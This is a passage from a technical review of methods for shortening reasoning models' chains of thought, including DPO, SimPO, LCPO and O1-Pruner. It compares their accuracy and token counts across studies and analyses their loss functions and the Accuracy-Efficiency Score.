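The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response's score must exceed the rejected response's. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. If the log-probability of every token in both traces falls by $d$, both averages also fall by $d$ and the difference between them stays the same, so a uniform drop no longer reduces the loss.

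Dividing each trace's log-probability by its token count is essential once the reference model is removed. A 600-token trace nearly always has a higher total log-probability than an 1,800-token one, so without the division the model would already rank the short trace higher before training.

Averaging also dilutes the useful change. Lowering the log-probability of each of those 12 tokens by 1 reduces the average of an 1,800-token trace by 12/1,800, which with $\beta = 2$ adds only 0.013 to the margin. Most of the margin therefore has to come from the rest of the text, which may have little to do with the decision to keep checking. The margin can still grow while both averages fall, as long as the rejected trace's average falls faster.

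In many pairs where the short trace is the chosen one, the model may also give the long trace a higher average log-probability before training starts. Meng and colleagues found that longer responses had higher average log-probabilities on held-out chat data, with a rank correlation of 0.34 after SimPO training and 0.59 after DPO. Reasoning traces seem likely to behave the same way, because repeated working is easy to predict.

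SimPO has no explicit limit on how far training moves the model from its starting point. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with careful tuning, but they warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. To prevent this, they rely on a small learning rate and varied data. A set of short and long solutions to mathematics problems is much less varied than the chat data they used.

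### Choosing the two traces

Most studies use the shortest correct sample as the chosen response. In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by also training on the fifth-shortest and tenth-shortest traces. The choice had a modest effect on length: models trained on the shortest, fifth-shortest and tenth-shortest traces used 2,170, 2,376 and 2,427 tokens per correct answer on MATH500, respectively. Accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. The shortest trace in tokens also had the fewest reasoning steps for only 34% of questions.

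The rejected response can be the longest sample or the greedy response, which is what the model writes by default. In preliminary experiments, Chen and colleagues found that the longest of ten samples worked better, possibly because it gives a clearer contrast. On their training questions, the longest correct sample exceeded the shortest by an average of 1,207 tokens, compared with 383 for the greedy response. The longest samples also contained 4.1 solutions each, compared with 3.1 for greedy decoding, so they gave the model more rechecking to unlearn. The wider length gap strengthens the length effect in DPO, where a uniform drop in per-token log-probability raises the margin about three times as fast with the longest sample as with the greedy one.

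A wrong trace can also serve as the rejected response if it is longer than the chosen one. This teaches correctness and brevity together, and it adds questions that the model solves only some of the time to the training data. But as Hong and colleagues point out, wrong traces are often long because the problem is hard. Training on such pairs may therefore make the model less likely to keep reasoning when it needs to.

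Requiring a minimum length gap excludes pairs whose lengths differ only by chance. Pan and colleagues use a correct trace as the rejected one only if it has at least five more steps than the chosen trace and 1.5 times as many tokens, the same token ratio that Moonshot AI used for Kimi k1.5. A wrong trace only has to have more steps and more tokens than the chosen one.

### Four training methods on QwQ-32B-Preview

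To compare the losses directly, Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview on pairs of shortest and longest samples with each of the three preference methods, then tested the resulting models and the SFT model described earlier on MATH500.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens | Solutions per response | Outcome efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 2,408 | 3.2 | 52.3% |
| SFT | 93.2% | 2,360 | 3.0 | 60.4% |
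| DPO | 94.0% | 1,930 | 2.7 | 65.8% |
| RPO | 91.6% | 2,016 | 2.7 | 64.8% |
| SimPO | 92.4% | 1,872 | 2.5 | 67.6% |

All three preference methods shortened responses far more than SFT. SimPO cut them by 22%, DPO by 20% and RPO by 16%. Chen and colleagues used SimPO for the rest of their work because it gave the shortest responses, though DPO's were only 58 tokens longer and DPO scored 1.6 points higher.

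The accuracy differences are small. Of the 500 questions in MATH500, DPO got five more right than the original model and RPO got seven fewer. The twelve-question gap between DPO and RPO is less likely to be noise, and it goes against the idea that the extra likelihood term protects accuracy. The term's effect on length is easier to explain, because the term pulls the model towards SFT, which shortened responses by only 2% here.

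After SimPO training, the model still wrote an average of 2.5 solutions per response on MATH500, the same average as in the short samples used for training. The match may be a coincidence because the question sets differ, but those samples still contain some rechecking, which is a good reason to run SimPO on truncated traces instead.

### A length preference from 400 pairs

Hong and colleagues tried to teach the same preference with as little data as possible. They kept the 988 of 1,389 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had solved in all 16 attempts, and paired the shortest response to each problem with the longest. They trained for 50 steps, with eight pairs per step. Sampling and training together took about 10 hours on an A100 GPU, and most of that time went to sampling.

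They then calculated how large a margin each loss needs before its gradient becomes negligible, which they took to be a margin of 5, where $\sigma$ is 0.993. With their settings for DPO ($\beta = 0.1$), the log-probability of the chosen trace has to gain 5/0.1 = 50 nats on that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. That is a small shift per token in traces of thousands of tokens. With their settings for SimPO ($\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 0.5$), the gap between the two traces' average log-probabilities has to reach (5 + 0.5)/2 = 2.75 nats per token. A typical token in the rejected trace would then be about 16 times less probable than one in the chosen trace. No usable model would have a gap this large, so in practice SimPO training ends well before this point.

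Their own loss, length controlled preference optimization (LCPO), uses odds instead. Let $p$ be the exponential of the average log-probability, which is a kind of typical probability per token. The loss is

$$L_{\text{LCPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right).$$

Odds magnify small differences between predictable texts. If $p_w$ is 0.80 and $p_l$ is 0.76, the LCPO margin is 0.23, while the SimPO margin with $\beta = 2$ is 0.10 before subtracting $\gamma$. LCPO thus behaves roughly like SimPO with a larger, self-adjusting $\beta$ and no target margin.

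| Loss | Learning rate | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.2% | 4,223 | 91.8% | 1,677 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 92.0% | 2,823 | 92.8% | 1,059 |
| ORPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 91.2% | 3,137 | 91.4% | 988 |
| LCPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 91.4% | 2,033 | 93.0% | 796 |
| SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 91.8% | 3,750 | 92.9% | 1,687 |
| SimPER | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 91.8% | 3,832 | 92.2% | 1,629 |

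ORPO combines the odds term with the SFT loss, and SimPER compares the typical probabilities directly. Hong and colleagues attribute the differences in shortening to the form of each loss, but the learning rates explain them at least as well. SimPO and SimPER, which barely shortened responses, were trained at a tenth of the rate used for the others. In the fairer comparison between LCPO and DPO, LCPO cut the length of MATH500 responses by 52% and DPO by 33%.

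Across six mathematics sets, LCPO shortened the 7B model's responses by an average of 54%. Accuracy rose on two sets and fell on four, with the largest loss, 2.7 points, on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The 1.5B version's responses became 57% shorter, with almost no loss of accuracy. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the 7B model used 34% fewer tokens and scored slightly higher, although all the training data was mathematics.

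The choice of questions mattered a good deal. With unfiltered data, LCPO shortened MATH500 traces by 30% instead of 52%. Training on the 52 questions the model never solved, with a short wrong answer preferred to a long wrong one, still cut length by 26% and left accuracy at 92.0%. Correct labels evidently matter little in such a short run. However, Hong and colleagues limited the training context to 2,300 tokens, while the chosen traces averaged 2,232 tokens on always-solved questions and about 3,700 on never-solved ones. If the software truncated longer traces, as training software commonly does, the model often trained on only the openings of both the chosen and rejected traces. It may have learned to reason concisely more than it learned when to stop.

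### When both traces become less likely

Training on short chosen traces can lower accuracy. Pan and colleagues attribute this to gradient entanglement, a problem that Yuan and colleagues described in 2024. Two correct solutions to the same question share much of their wording and reasoning, so an update that lowers the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other.

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, that is, the directions in weight space that raise each one fastest. A small DPO step moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

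$$\Delta\log\pi_w \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\!\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\log\pi_l \propto g_w\!\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

Suppose $g_w$ has length 1 and $g_l$ has length 2, which might happen when the rejected trace is much longer, and their cosine similarity is 0.7. Their dot product is then 1.4. The log-probability of the chosen trace changes by 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, and that of the rejected trace by 1.4 − 4 = −2.6. The margin grows by 2.2, so the loss falls even though both traces become less likely. A uniform drop in log-probability per token is one form of this problem.

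Pan and colleagues tracked 1,000 pairs during training. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected traces both fell in 75.4% of pairs and both rose in 21.2%. The chosen trace's log-probability rose while the rejected one's fell, as intended, in only 3.4%. SimPO raised that share to 14.4%. It gives the chosen gradient more weight, by a factor of $T_l/T_w$, but evidently not enough to produce the intended result in most pairs.

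The likelihood term in RPO adds weight to $g_w$ directly. In the example, raising its weight from 1 to 1.5 changes the chosen trace by 1.5 − 1.4 = +0.1, while the rejected one still falls, by 1.9. Pan and colleagues tested this on pairs that they built by Kimi k1.5's rule, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens, correct answers only |
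|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 92.4% | 3,709 |
| DPO | 51.3% | 90.4% | 2,777 |
| DPO plus likelihood term | 55.8% | 92.8% | 2,373 |

Adding the term while training on the same pairs recovered the lost accuracy and also shortened the answers. The accuracy figures are averages over 16 runs. Without the term, accuracy fell most outside mathematics. The DPO model's score on LiveCodeBench dropped from 31.3% to 17.0%, and its correct answers there were half as long as before. The 1.5B model's score there stayed at 14.6%.

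Averaging token counts over correct answers alone leaves out the long traces of failed attempts. DPO cut average length by 25% on that measure, but by 12% over all MATH500 responses, from 4,621 tokens to 4,074.

ChainPrune combines this loss with a different way of producing the chosen trace. It splits 16 sampled traces into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing if swapping one for the other doesn't make the model less certain of the rest. A path through the resulting tree can join the opening of one sample to the ending of another, and the shortest correct path becomes the chosen response. The trained 7B model reached 93.0% on MATH500 with an average of 2,643 tokens across all responses, a cut of 43%. Most of the improvement over plain DPO seems to come from the loss, since the merged traces reduced the average length of correct responses only from 2,373 tokens to 2,170.

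Hong and colleagues argue that the likelihood term interferes with learning a length preference, and they found that ORPO approached LCPO's results as they reduced the relative weight of its SFT loss. Pan and colleagues consider the term essential. Both could be right, because the balance between the two parts of the loss shifts during training. DPO weights the gradient of the chosen trace's log-likelihood by $\beta\,\sigma(-M)$, which shrinks as the margin $M$ grows, while the likelihood term's weight stays at $\lambda$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the two weights are equal at the start, but at a margin of 5 the likelihood term's is about 75 times larger and the training has in effect become SFT. A run of 50 steps may end before plain preference training does much harm, whereas the likelihood term is more necessary in a longer run on pairs with a wide length gap. The RPO result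 from Chen and colleagues still doesn't fit this explanation, and nobody has tested it by varying $\lambda$ and the number of training steps together.

### Edited traces as the chosen response

Using unedited samples limits how short the chosen trace can be. In *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely*, An, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited the samples before training. Their procedure splits a trace at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". After each segment, it makes the model answer immediately, ten times, and cuts the trace at the first point where all ten answers are right. The model then writes a brief ending. Finally, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct marks segments that contribute nothing, and the procedure deletes them if the model still reaches the right answer without them.

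Training uses SimPO, with the edited trace as the chosen response and the longest unedited sample as the rejected one. Editing also produces pairs for some questions where all four samples were wrong, an advantage over selecting the shortest correct sample, which drops such questions. Editing can do this because a wrong trace sometimes passes through a point from which the model can answer correctly. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, it turned 15.6% of the wrong responses into correct ones.

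After training, the 1.5B model's responses on the MATH test set shortened from 3,543 tokens to 1,936, and accuracy rose from 79.8% to 85.5%. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 21.4% to 28.0%. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a stronger model of the same size, improved much less, from 88.5% to 89.1% on MATH with 26% fewer tokens.

The token limit probably explains much of the large accuracy gains. An and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens, and the original 1.5B model averaged 7,359 on AIME 2024, so it must often have hit the limit. Hong and colleagues measured 29.2% accuracy for the same original model on the same problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens, slightly more than the edited-trace model scored under the tighter limit. Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning may therefore come from answers that now finish in time, which helps users who face such a limit but isn't evidence that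 the model solves harder problems.

### Abandoning good ideas too early

A trace can be long because the model checks too much, or because it abandons an approach that would work, tries another, and abandons that too. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the second problem under-thinking. Like overthinking, it wastes tokens, but the remedy is for the model to stay with its current approach longer.

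Peng and colleagues look for points where the model changes direction, marked by phrases such as "another approach" or by a spike in the model's uncertainty on both sides of a break between steps. They then give the model the question and one segment of reasoning and let it continue, while making words such as "wait", "but" and "however" almost impossible to produce. If the model reaches the right answer, the segment was worth pursuing, and the completed solution becomes the chosen continuation. The rest of the original trace, where the model abandoned that approach, becomes the rejected one. A SimPO loss compares the two continuations, so the training signal starts where the model went wrong instead of covering the whole trace.

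On four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this cut average token use by 19% to 35% across three mathematics sets and LiveCodeBench, while average accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points. As in the work of An and colleagues, the limit on response length may explain part of the accuracy gain. The limit was 14,336 tokens, and the original models averaged between 9,000 and 11,300 on AIME 2024.

To test whether such training makes a model stick with its first idea even when it is wrong, Peng and colleagues had the models continue from opening segments that another model had judged incorrect. The 1.5B model reached the right answer 20.3% of the time after training, compared with 13.2% before. Qwen3-8B went from 23.5% to 26.6%, and both models used about 30% fewer tokens. The token limit may have contributed to these gains too, but there is no sign that the models had lost the ability to change course.

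### Why the rankings change between studies

Peng and colleagues also trained on whole traces with the standard losses, so their results can be compared with the earlier ones. The table gives average tokens on MATH500 over all responses.

| Study | Model | Original | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | QwQ-32B-Preview | 2,408 | 2,360 | 1,930 | 1,872 |
| Hong and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4,223 | 3,844 | 2,823 | 3,750 |
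| Pan and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4,621 | 2,717 | 4,074 | – |
| Peng and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4,385 | 2,650 | 4,273 | 4,049 |
| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 4,724 | 3,181 | 4,495 | 2,908 |

No loss is consistently best. DPO shortened responses by a third in one study and by 3% in another, and SFT went from the weakest method to the strongest on one of the models. Where SFT shortened responses most, accuracy fell by about 1.6 points on both R1-Distill models but did not fall on Qwen3-8B.

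Peng and colleagues blame DPO's weak results on its sensitivity to length differences, which is the effect derived above. This is plausible, but they don't report the log-probabilities that would confirm it. Length sensitivity also can't be the only cause, because Chen and colleagues got a 20% cut from DPO with an average gap of 1,207 tokens between the two traces. The studies also differ in learning rate, the difficulty of the training questions and the source of the chosen traces, and any of these could matter as much as the loss.

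A practitioner can check for the length effect by logging the average per-token change in log-probability from the reference model, separately for chosen and rejected traces. If both averages fall by about the same amount while the DPO loss improves, the margin comes from the difference in length. If the rejected average falls and the chosen average stays steady, the model is at least learning to distinguish the two kinds of trace.

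## Length-harmonizing fine-tuning with a fixed set of samples

Preference training uses two samples at a time and usually leaves out the rest of the collection. In *O1-Pruner*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) score every stored sample by comparing its length and correctness with the model's averages on the same question, then train on those scores. They call this length-harmonizing fine-tuning. The first version appeared in January 2025 and the conference version in July 2026. The experimental results below come from the first version.

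### Accuracy at different trace lengths

Shortening traces is safe only if a model's short traces are about as accurate as its long ones. To check this, Luo and colleagues drew 512 samples for each of 64 problems, sorted them into intervals by length and measured the accuracy in each interval. For Marco-o1, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 75.3% as the traces got longer. For QwQ-32B-Preview, accuracy was highest in the second-shortest interval.

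This doesn't mean that writing less makes a model more accurate, because mistakes can also make traces longer. But both models had plenty of short traces that were roughly as good as their long ones, which is all the method requires, since training can then make those short traces more likely.

### From a constraint to a reward

As before, $T(y)$ is the length of a trace $y$ and $C(x,y)$ is its correctness, 1 or 0. The practitioner computes two averages over the $K$ reference-model samples for each question:

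$$\bar T(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} T(y_k), \qquad \bar C(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} C(x,y_k).$$

The goal is to make the trained model's traces as short as possible, relative to these averages, without making it less accurate than the reference model:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\bar T(x)}{T(y)} - 1\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\bar C(x)],$$

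where $y$ comes from the model in training. Using a ratio makes the length score relative to the question. A 2,000-token trace scores well on a question that usually takes 4,000 tokens and badly on one that usually takes 500.

Gradient descent can't easily enforce a constraint of this kind, so Luo and colleagues move it into the objective with a weight $\lambda$. The result is the Length-Harmonizing Reward:

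$$R(x,y) = \frac{\bar T(x)}{T(y)} - 1 + \lambda\,\big(C(x,y) - \bar C(x)\big).$$

This step weakens the guarantee, because the constraint rules out any loss of average accuracy, while a fixed $\lambda$ only penalizes it. A large enough reduction in length can outweigh that penalty. Luo and colleagues use $\lambda = 2$ in their main experiments, so a correct trace always scores 2 more than a wrong trace of the same length.

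Suppose the reference model averages 1,000 tokens on a question and gets it right 75% of the time. A correct 600-token trace scores 1,000/600 − 1 + 2 × 0.25, or about 1.17. The table also covers other traces and a harder question with the same average length, on which only 2 of 16 samples were right.

| Trace | Score at 75% reference accuracy | Score at 12.5% reference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 600 tokens | 1.17 | 2.42 |
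| Correct, 1,600 tokens | 0.125 | 1.375 |
| Wrong, 600 tokens | −0.83 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, 1,600 tokens | −1.875 | −0.625 |

The length term rewards short traces more than it penalizes long ones. A trace at half the average length gains 1 and a trace at a tenth of it gains 9, but no trace can lose more than 1. Very long traces therefore score only slightly worse than moderately long ones, and an extremely short trace can outscore a correct one of normal length.

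### When a short wrong answer earns a positive score

Setting $C = 0$ and asking when $R$ is positive gives the condition

$$T(y) < \frac{\bar T(x)}{1 + \lambda\,\bar C(x)}.$$

With $\lambda = 2$ and an average trace length of 1,000 tokens, a wrong trace must be shorter than 333 tokens to get a positive score if the reference model always solves the question. The threshold rises to 400 tokens if the model solves it 75% of the time, and to 800 if it solves it 12.5% of the time. If the model never solves the question, every wrong trace of below-average length gets a positive score. Training then encourages the model to stop reasoning sooner on the questions it is least able to solve.

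There is a compensating effect. A correct trace scores below zero only if $\lambda(1-\bar C)$ is less than 1 and

$$T(y) > \frac{\bar T(x)}{1 - \lambda\,(1-\bar C(x))}.$$

At 75% reference accuracy, training discourages a correct trace only if it exceeds 2,000 tokens. At 50% or below, a correct trace scores above zero at any length, so training always reinforces long reasoning that succeeds on a hard question.

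Practitioners worried about the first effect can drop questions the model never solves, or reward brevity only in correct traces. HMPO's online reward does something similar by multiplying the accuracy and length terms.

### The clipped loss

Training compares each stored trace's probability under the current model with its probability under the reference model:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad L = -\min\big(\rho R,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,R\big).$$

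The clip function replaces any value outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. The loss comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm. At the start $\rho$ is 1, and the update is like SFT on weighted examples, except that a negative weight makes an example less likely. A trace with a positive score stops contributing to the gradient once its probability reaches $1+\epsilon$ times its starting value, and a trace with a negative score stops once its probability falls to $1-\epsilon$ times its starting value.

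Unlike in DPO, a good trace's loss term rises when the trace becomes less likely, and pushing a bad trace's probability towards zero brings no benefit.

In ordinary PPO, the denominator of $\rho$ comes from a recent copy of the model, which also generates new samples after every few updates. O1-Pruner keeps the reference model in the denominator throughout. Luo and colleagues draw all the samples from that model, compute the two averages once, and then update the model being trained on a random selection of the stored samples for each question. Computing the loss requires no new traces, so the method is offline even though its loss comes from RL.

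The ratio also corrects for the fact that the samples come from the old model. Without clipping,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\rho R] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R],$$

so the average over stored samples is an unbiased estimate of the current model's reward. With 12 or 16 samples per question, though, the estimate is useful only while the two models are close.

As written, the ratio covers the whole trace, so the clip is very tight. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common choice in PPO, a 1,000-token trace reaches the upper limit once its log-probability rises by 0.18, an average of 0.00018 per token. Software that calculates a separate ratio for each token allows much larger changes, so the choice of ratio matters when reimplementing the method.

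### Results on Marco-o1 and QwQ

Luo and colleagues trained on 5,000 problems from the MATH training set, with 16 samples per problem for Marco-o1 and 12 for QwQ-32B-Preview. They updated all of Marco-o1's weights but froze part of QwQ because they lacked the computing power to train all of it. They tested the models on MATH, GSM8K and GaoKao, a set of mathematics problems from the Chinese university entrance examination.

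The paper compares O1-Pruner with three simpler methods. The first was prompting the model to solve the problem as quickly as possible. The second, SFT, used the two shortest correct samples for each problem. The third, DPO, used the same two as chosen responses and the longest sample as the rejected one. The table gives QwQ's averages over the three test sets.

| Method on QwQ-32B-Preview | Accuracy | Tokens | Reduction in length |
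|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 1,717 | – |
| Fast-solving prompt | 88.1% | 1,411 | 18% |
| SFT | 88.5% | 1,620 | 6% |
| DPO | 88.9% | 1,575 | 8% |
| O1-Pruner | 89.3% | 1,121 | 35% |

On Marco-o1, O1-Pruner cut the average length by 41%, from 932 tokens to 554, and raised accuracy from 73.4% to 76.8%. SFT again shortened the traces only slightly, and DPO shortened them more but lowered accuracy. O1-Pruner also reduced running time on the MATH test set, from about two minutes to a little over one for Marco-o1 and from nearly six minutes to about four for QwQ.

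SFT's small effect on QwQ matches the 2% reduction that Chen and colleagues found. DPO's result is harder to accept as a fair measure of the method, since Chen and colleagues got a 20% reduction from DPO on the same model, and here even a prompt did better. Partial training or too low a learning rate may have weakened DPO's result. O1-Pruner clearly shortened the traces, but its lead over DPO on QwQ is probably partly due to a weak baseline.

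### Changing lambda and the difficulty of the problems

Luo and colleagues also trained Marco-o1 with other values of $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.8% | 527 |
| 1 | 76.0% | 532 |
| 2 | 76.8% | 554 |
| 5 | 76.3% | 656 |

At $\lambda = 0$, the reward ignores correctness, so a short wrong trace scores as well as a short correct one. Accuracy was still 1.4 points higher than before training, which suggests that rewarding short wrong answers did no serious damage. A likely reason is that Marco-o1's short traces were more accurate to begin with, so favoring short traces also weakly favored correct ones. Adding the correctness term raised accuracy another 2 points and added 27 tokens per response. Raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 5 lost about a quarter of the length reduction and did not improve accuracy.

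A second experiment split the training data into three groups by how often Marco-o1 had solved each problem. Training on the hardest group gave longer solutions and higher accuracy, while training on the easiest gave shorter solutions and no improvement in accuracy.

The reward explains this pattern fairly well. If the model always solves a question, $C - \bar C$ is zero for every sample, so their rewards differ only by length. If it solves the question half the time, the correctness term is +1 or −1, while the length term typically varies by about 0.3 for the spread of lengths assumed in the earlier example. The model therefore learns mostly brevity from easy questions and mostly correctness from questions of medium difficulty.

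Neither experiment shows harm from rewarding short wrong answers. But both report averages over school and competition problems, many of which Marco-o1 could already solve. The harm should be greatest on problems it rarely solves. A better test would measure accuracy on only those problems before and after training, both with and without the never-solved questions in the training set.

### The Accuracy-Efficiency Score

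To rank methods that change both accuracy and length, Luo and colleagues introduced the Accuracy-Efficiency Score (AES). It uses relative changes from the original model,

$$\Delta T = \frac{T_{\text{base}} - T_{\text{model}}}{T_{\text{base}}}, \qquad \Delta A = \frac{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{base}}},$$

where $T$ is average length and $A$ is accuracy, and weights losses of accuracy more heavily than gains:

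$$\text{AES} = \begin{cases} \Delta T + 3\,|\Delta A| & \text{if } \Delta A \ge 0,\\ \Delta T - 5\,|\Delta A| & \text{if } \Delta A < 0. \end{cases}$$

On QwQ, O1-Pruner reduced length by 34.7% and raised accuracy by 1.2% in relative terms. This gives 0.347 + 3 × 0.012, or 0.38, which matches the published score.

Some of the other scores in the January 2025 version don't follow from the formula. The last column of this table shows them recalculated from the published accuracies and lengths.

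| Result | Change in length | Relative change in accuracy | Published AES | Recalculated AES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-solving prompt, Marco-o1, GSM8K | −16% | −8.4% | 0.41 | −0.26 |
| Fast-solving prompt, QwQ, GaoKao | −12.5% | −0.8% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Fast-solving prompt, QwQ, GSM8K | −27.8% | +0.7% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DPO, QwQ, GaoKao | −7.4% | +0.9% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| O1-Pruner, QwQ, GSM8K | −31.3% | +1.5% | 0.36 | 0.36 |

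The published scores match the formula wherever accuracy rose. Where accuracy fell, they match $\Delta T + 3|\Delta A|$, which counts the loss as a gain. The calculation most likely took the absolute value of the change but didn't switch to the second line of the formula. This error raises the scores of the baselines that lost accuracy, but not those of O1-Pruner, whose average accuracy rose on both models, so correcting it widens O1-Pruner's lead.

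Other papers have adopted the score. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) and *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) keep the weights of 1, 3 and 5. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) writes the score as $\Delta T + \beta\,\Delta A$ and keeps the sign of $\Delta A$, which avoids the error above.

AES can mislead even when calculated correctly. A model can lose accuracy and still get a positive score, although *Beyond Token Length* (2025) says a positive score means that a model writes less while keeping or improving its accuracy. Halving the length adds 0.5, enough to cancel a 10% relative loss of accuracy, so a model that falls from 90% to 82% while halving its output still scores +0.06. Because AES uses relative changes, a change of the same number of points also counts for more on a hard test. A 3-point loss takes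 0.5 off the score if the original accuracy was 30%, but only 0.17 if it was 90%.

The choice of metric can matter a lot. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, describe about a dozen alternatives and point out that the field has no shared standard for models, test sets or sampling settings. One alternative divides the square of accuracy by average length, so halving the length makes up for a 29% relative loss of accuracy. Accuracy and length are easier to interpret when reported separately.

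### O1-Pruner on other models

Later studies used O1-Pruner as a baseline, which gives some idea of how well its results hold up. *Ada-R1* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the 7B and 1.5B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, but this isn't an independent test, because the same researcher led both projects. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented it for the same two models, using 40,000 competition problems. *AutoL2S* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the two Bespoke-Stratos models, which are conventional models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

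| Study | Model | O1-Pruner accuracy | O1-Pruner length | DPO accuracy | DPO length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, *Ada-R1* | R1-Distill 7B | +1.0 points | −35% | −1.1 points | −33% |
| Luo and colleagues, *Ada-R1* | R1-Distill 1.5B | +2.1 points | −34% | −1.8 points | −35% |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill 7B | −2.7 points | −25% | −0.6 points | −30% |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill 1.5B | −1.0 points | −34% | +0.8 points | −18% |
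| Luo and colleagues, *AutoL2S* | Bespoke-Stratos 7B | +1.2 points | −13% | – | – |
| Luo and colleagues, *AutoL2S* | Bespoke-Stratos 3B | +1.9 points | −25% | – | – |

The accuracy figures for *Ada-R1* are recalculated over all five of its test sets. The paper's published accuracy averages, +2.48% and +2.18% for O1-Pruner, are relative changes and match only the first three sets, while its length averages for O1-Pruner cover all five.

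O1-Pruner shortened the traces in every test, by between 13% and 35%, but it did not reliably preserve accuracy. In the reimplementation by Zhang and colleagues, the 7B model lost 3.6 points on MATH500 and 4.3 on AIME 2024, where its traces became only 6% shorter, for an AES of −0.34. DPO did better on this model by both measures. In *Ada-R1*, O1-Pruner was more accurate than DPO but saved about the same number of tokens, so it did not repeat the large length advantage it had over DPO on QwQ.

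Differences in settings are at least as plausible a cause of the losses as harder training problems, since Zhang and colleagues were testing O1-Pruner as one of several baselines and had less reason to tune it. Harder problems could have contributed because more of them would have low reference accuracy, and training would then reward short wrong answers. But this should have hurt the 1.5B model more than the 7B model, and the 1.5B model lost only half a point on AIME and gained 1.6 on MATH500. Its accuracy fell mainly on the easy problems of GSM8K, from 79.0% to 74.8%, as length halved.

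The gains in *AutoL2S* are also uncertain. After training, the 3B model answered about five fewer of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions correctly and the 7B model about eight more, and both changes could be due to chance. The paper also gives a maximum output of 10,240 tokens but reports an average of 14,724 for the original 3B model on one test set, so at least one figure must be wrong.

### Other ways to weight stored samples

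Later methods also judge stored samples by length and correctness, but use the judgment differently. DAST, published by Shen and colleagues in 2025, ranks the samples for each question with a length-based reward, turns the ranking into preference pairs and trains on them with SimPO. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, it shortened the 7B model's traces by 33% and the 1.5B model's by 42%, more than O1-Pruner did for either model. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points for the 7B model and 0.6 points for the 1.5B model.

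*Ada-R1* applies the accuracy comparison to long and short styles of reasoning. It first averages the weights of a reasoning model and a version fine-tuned to write short solutions, so that the merged model can use either style. For each training question, it draws several samples from each of the two original models. If the long-reasoning samples are more accurate by more than a set margin, they become the chosen responses and the short ones the rejected responses; otherwise the short ones are chosen. Within the preferred style, a second set of pairs favours the shortest correct sample over the longest ones. The merged model then trains on both sets with DPO.

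On the 7B model, this shortened responses by 51%, compared with 35% for O1-Pruner. However, it lowered average accuracy over the five test sets by 0.9 points relative to the original model, while O1-Pruner raised it by 1.0. O1-Pruner shortens responses less because its samples all come from one reasoning model, so it can only favour the shorter end of that model's usual range.

*Too Long, Do Re-weighting for Efficient LLM Reasoning Compression* (2026) weights types of data instead of individual samples. It mixes short, direct solutions with long reasoning traces and continually adjusts their balance during training. This shortened the output of the R1-Distill models and others by nearly 40% while maintaining accuracy.

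AdaptThink, the method Zhang and colleagues tested against these baselines, trains online but starts from almost the same constrained problem. It replaces the length ratio with a fixed bonus of 0.05 for answering without a reasoning trace. The rest of the reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the reference model's average accuracy on the question. A wrong answer can then score above zero only if the reference model solves the question less than 5% of the time, which with 16 reference samples means it never solved it. An offline reward could cap its length term in the same way, but this would weaken the incentive to shorten traces that are already fairly short.

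## Cutting repeated solutions and steps out of a trace

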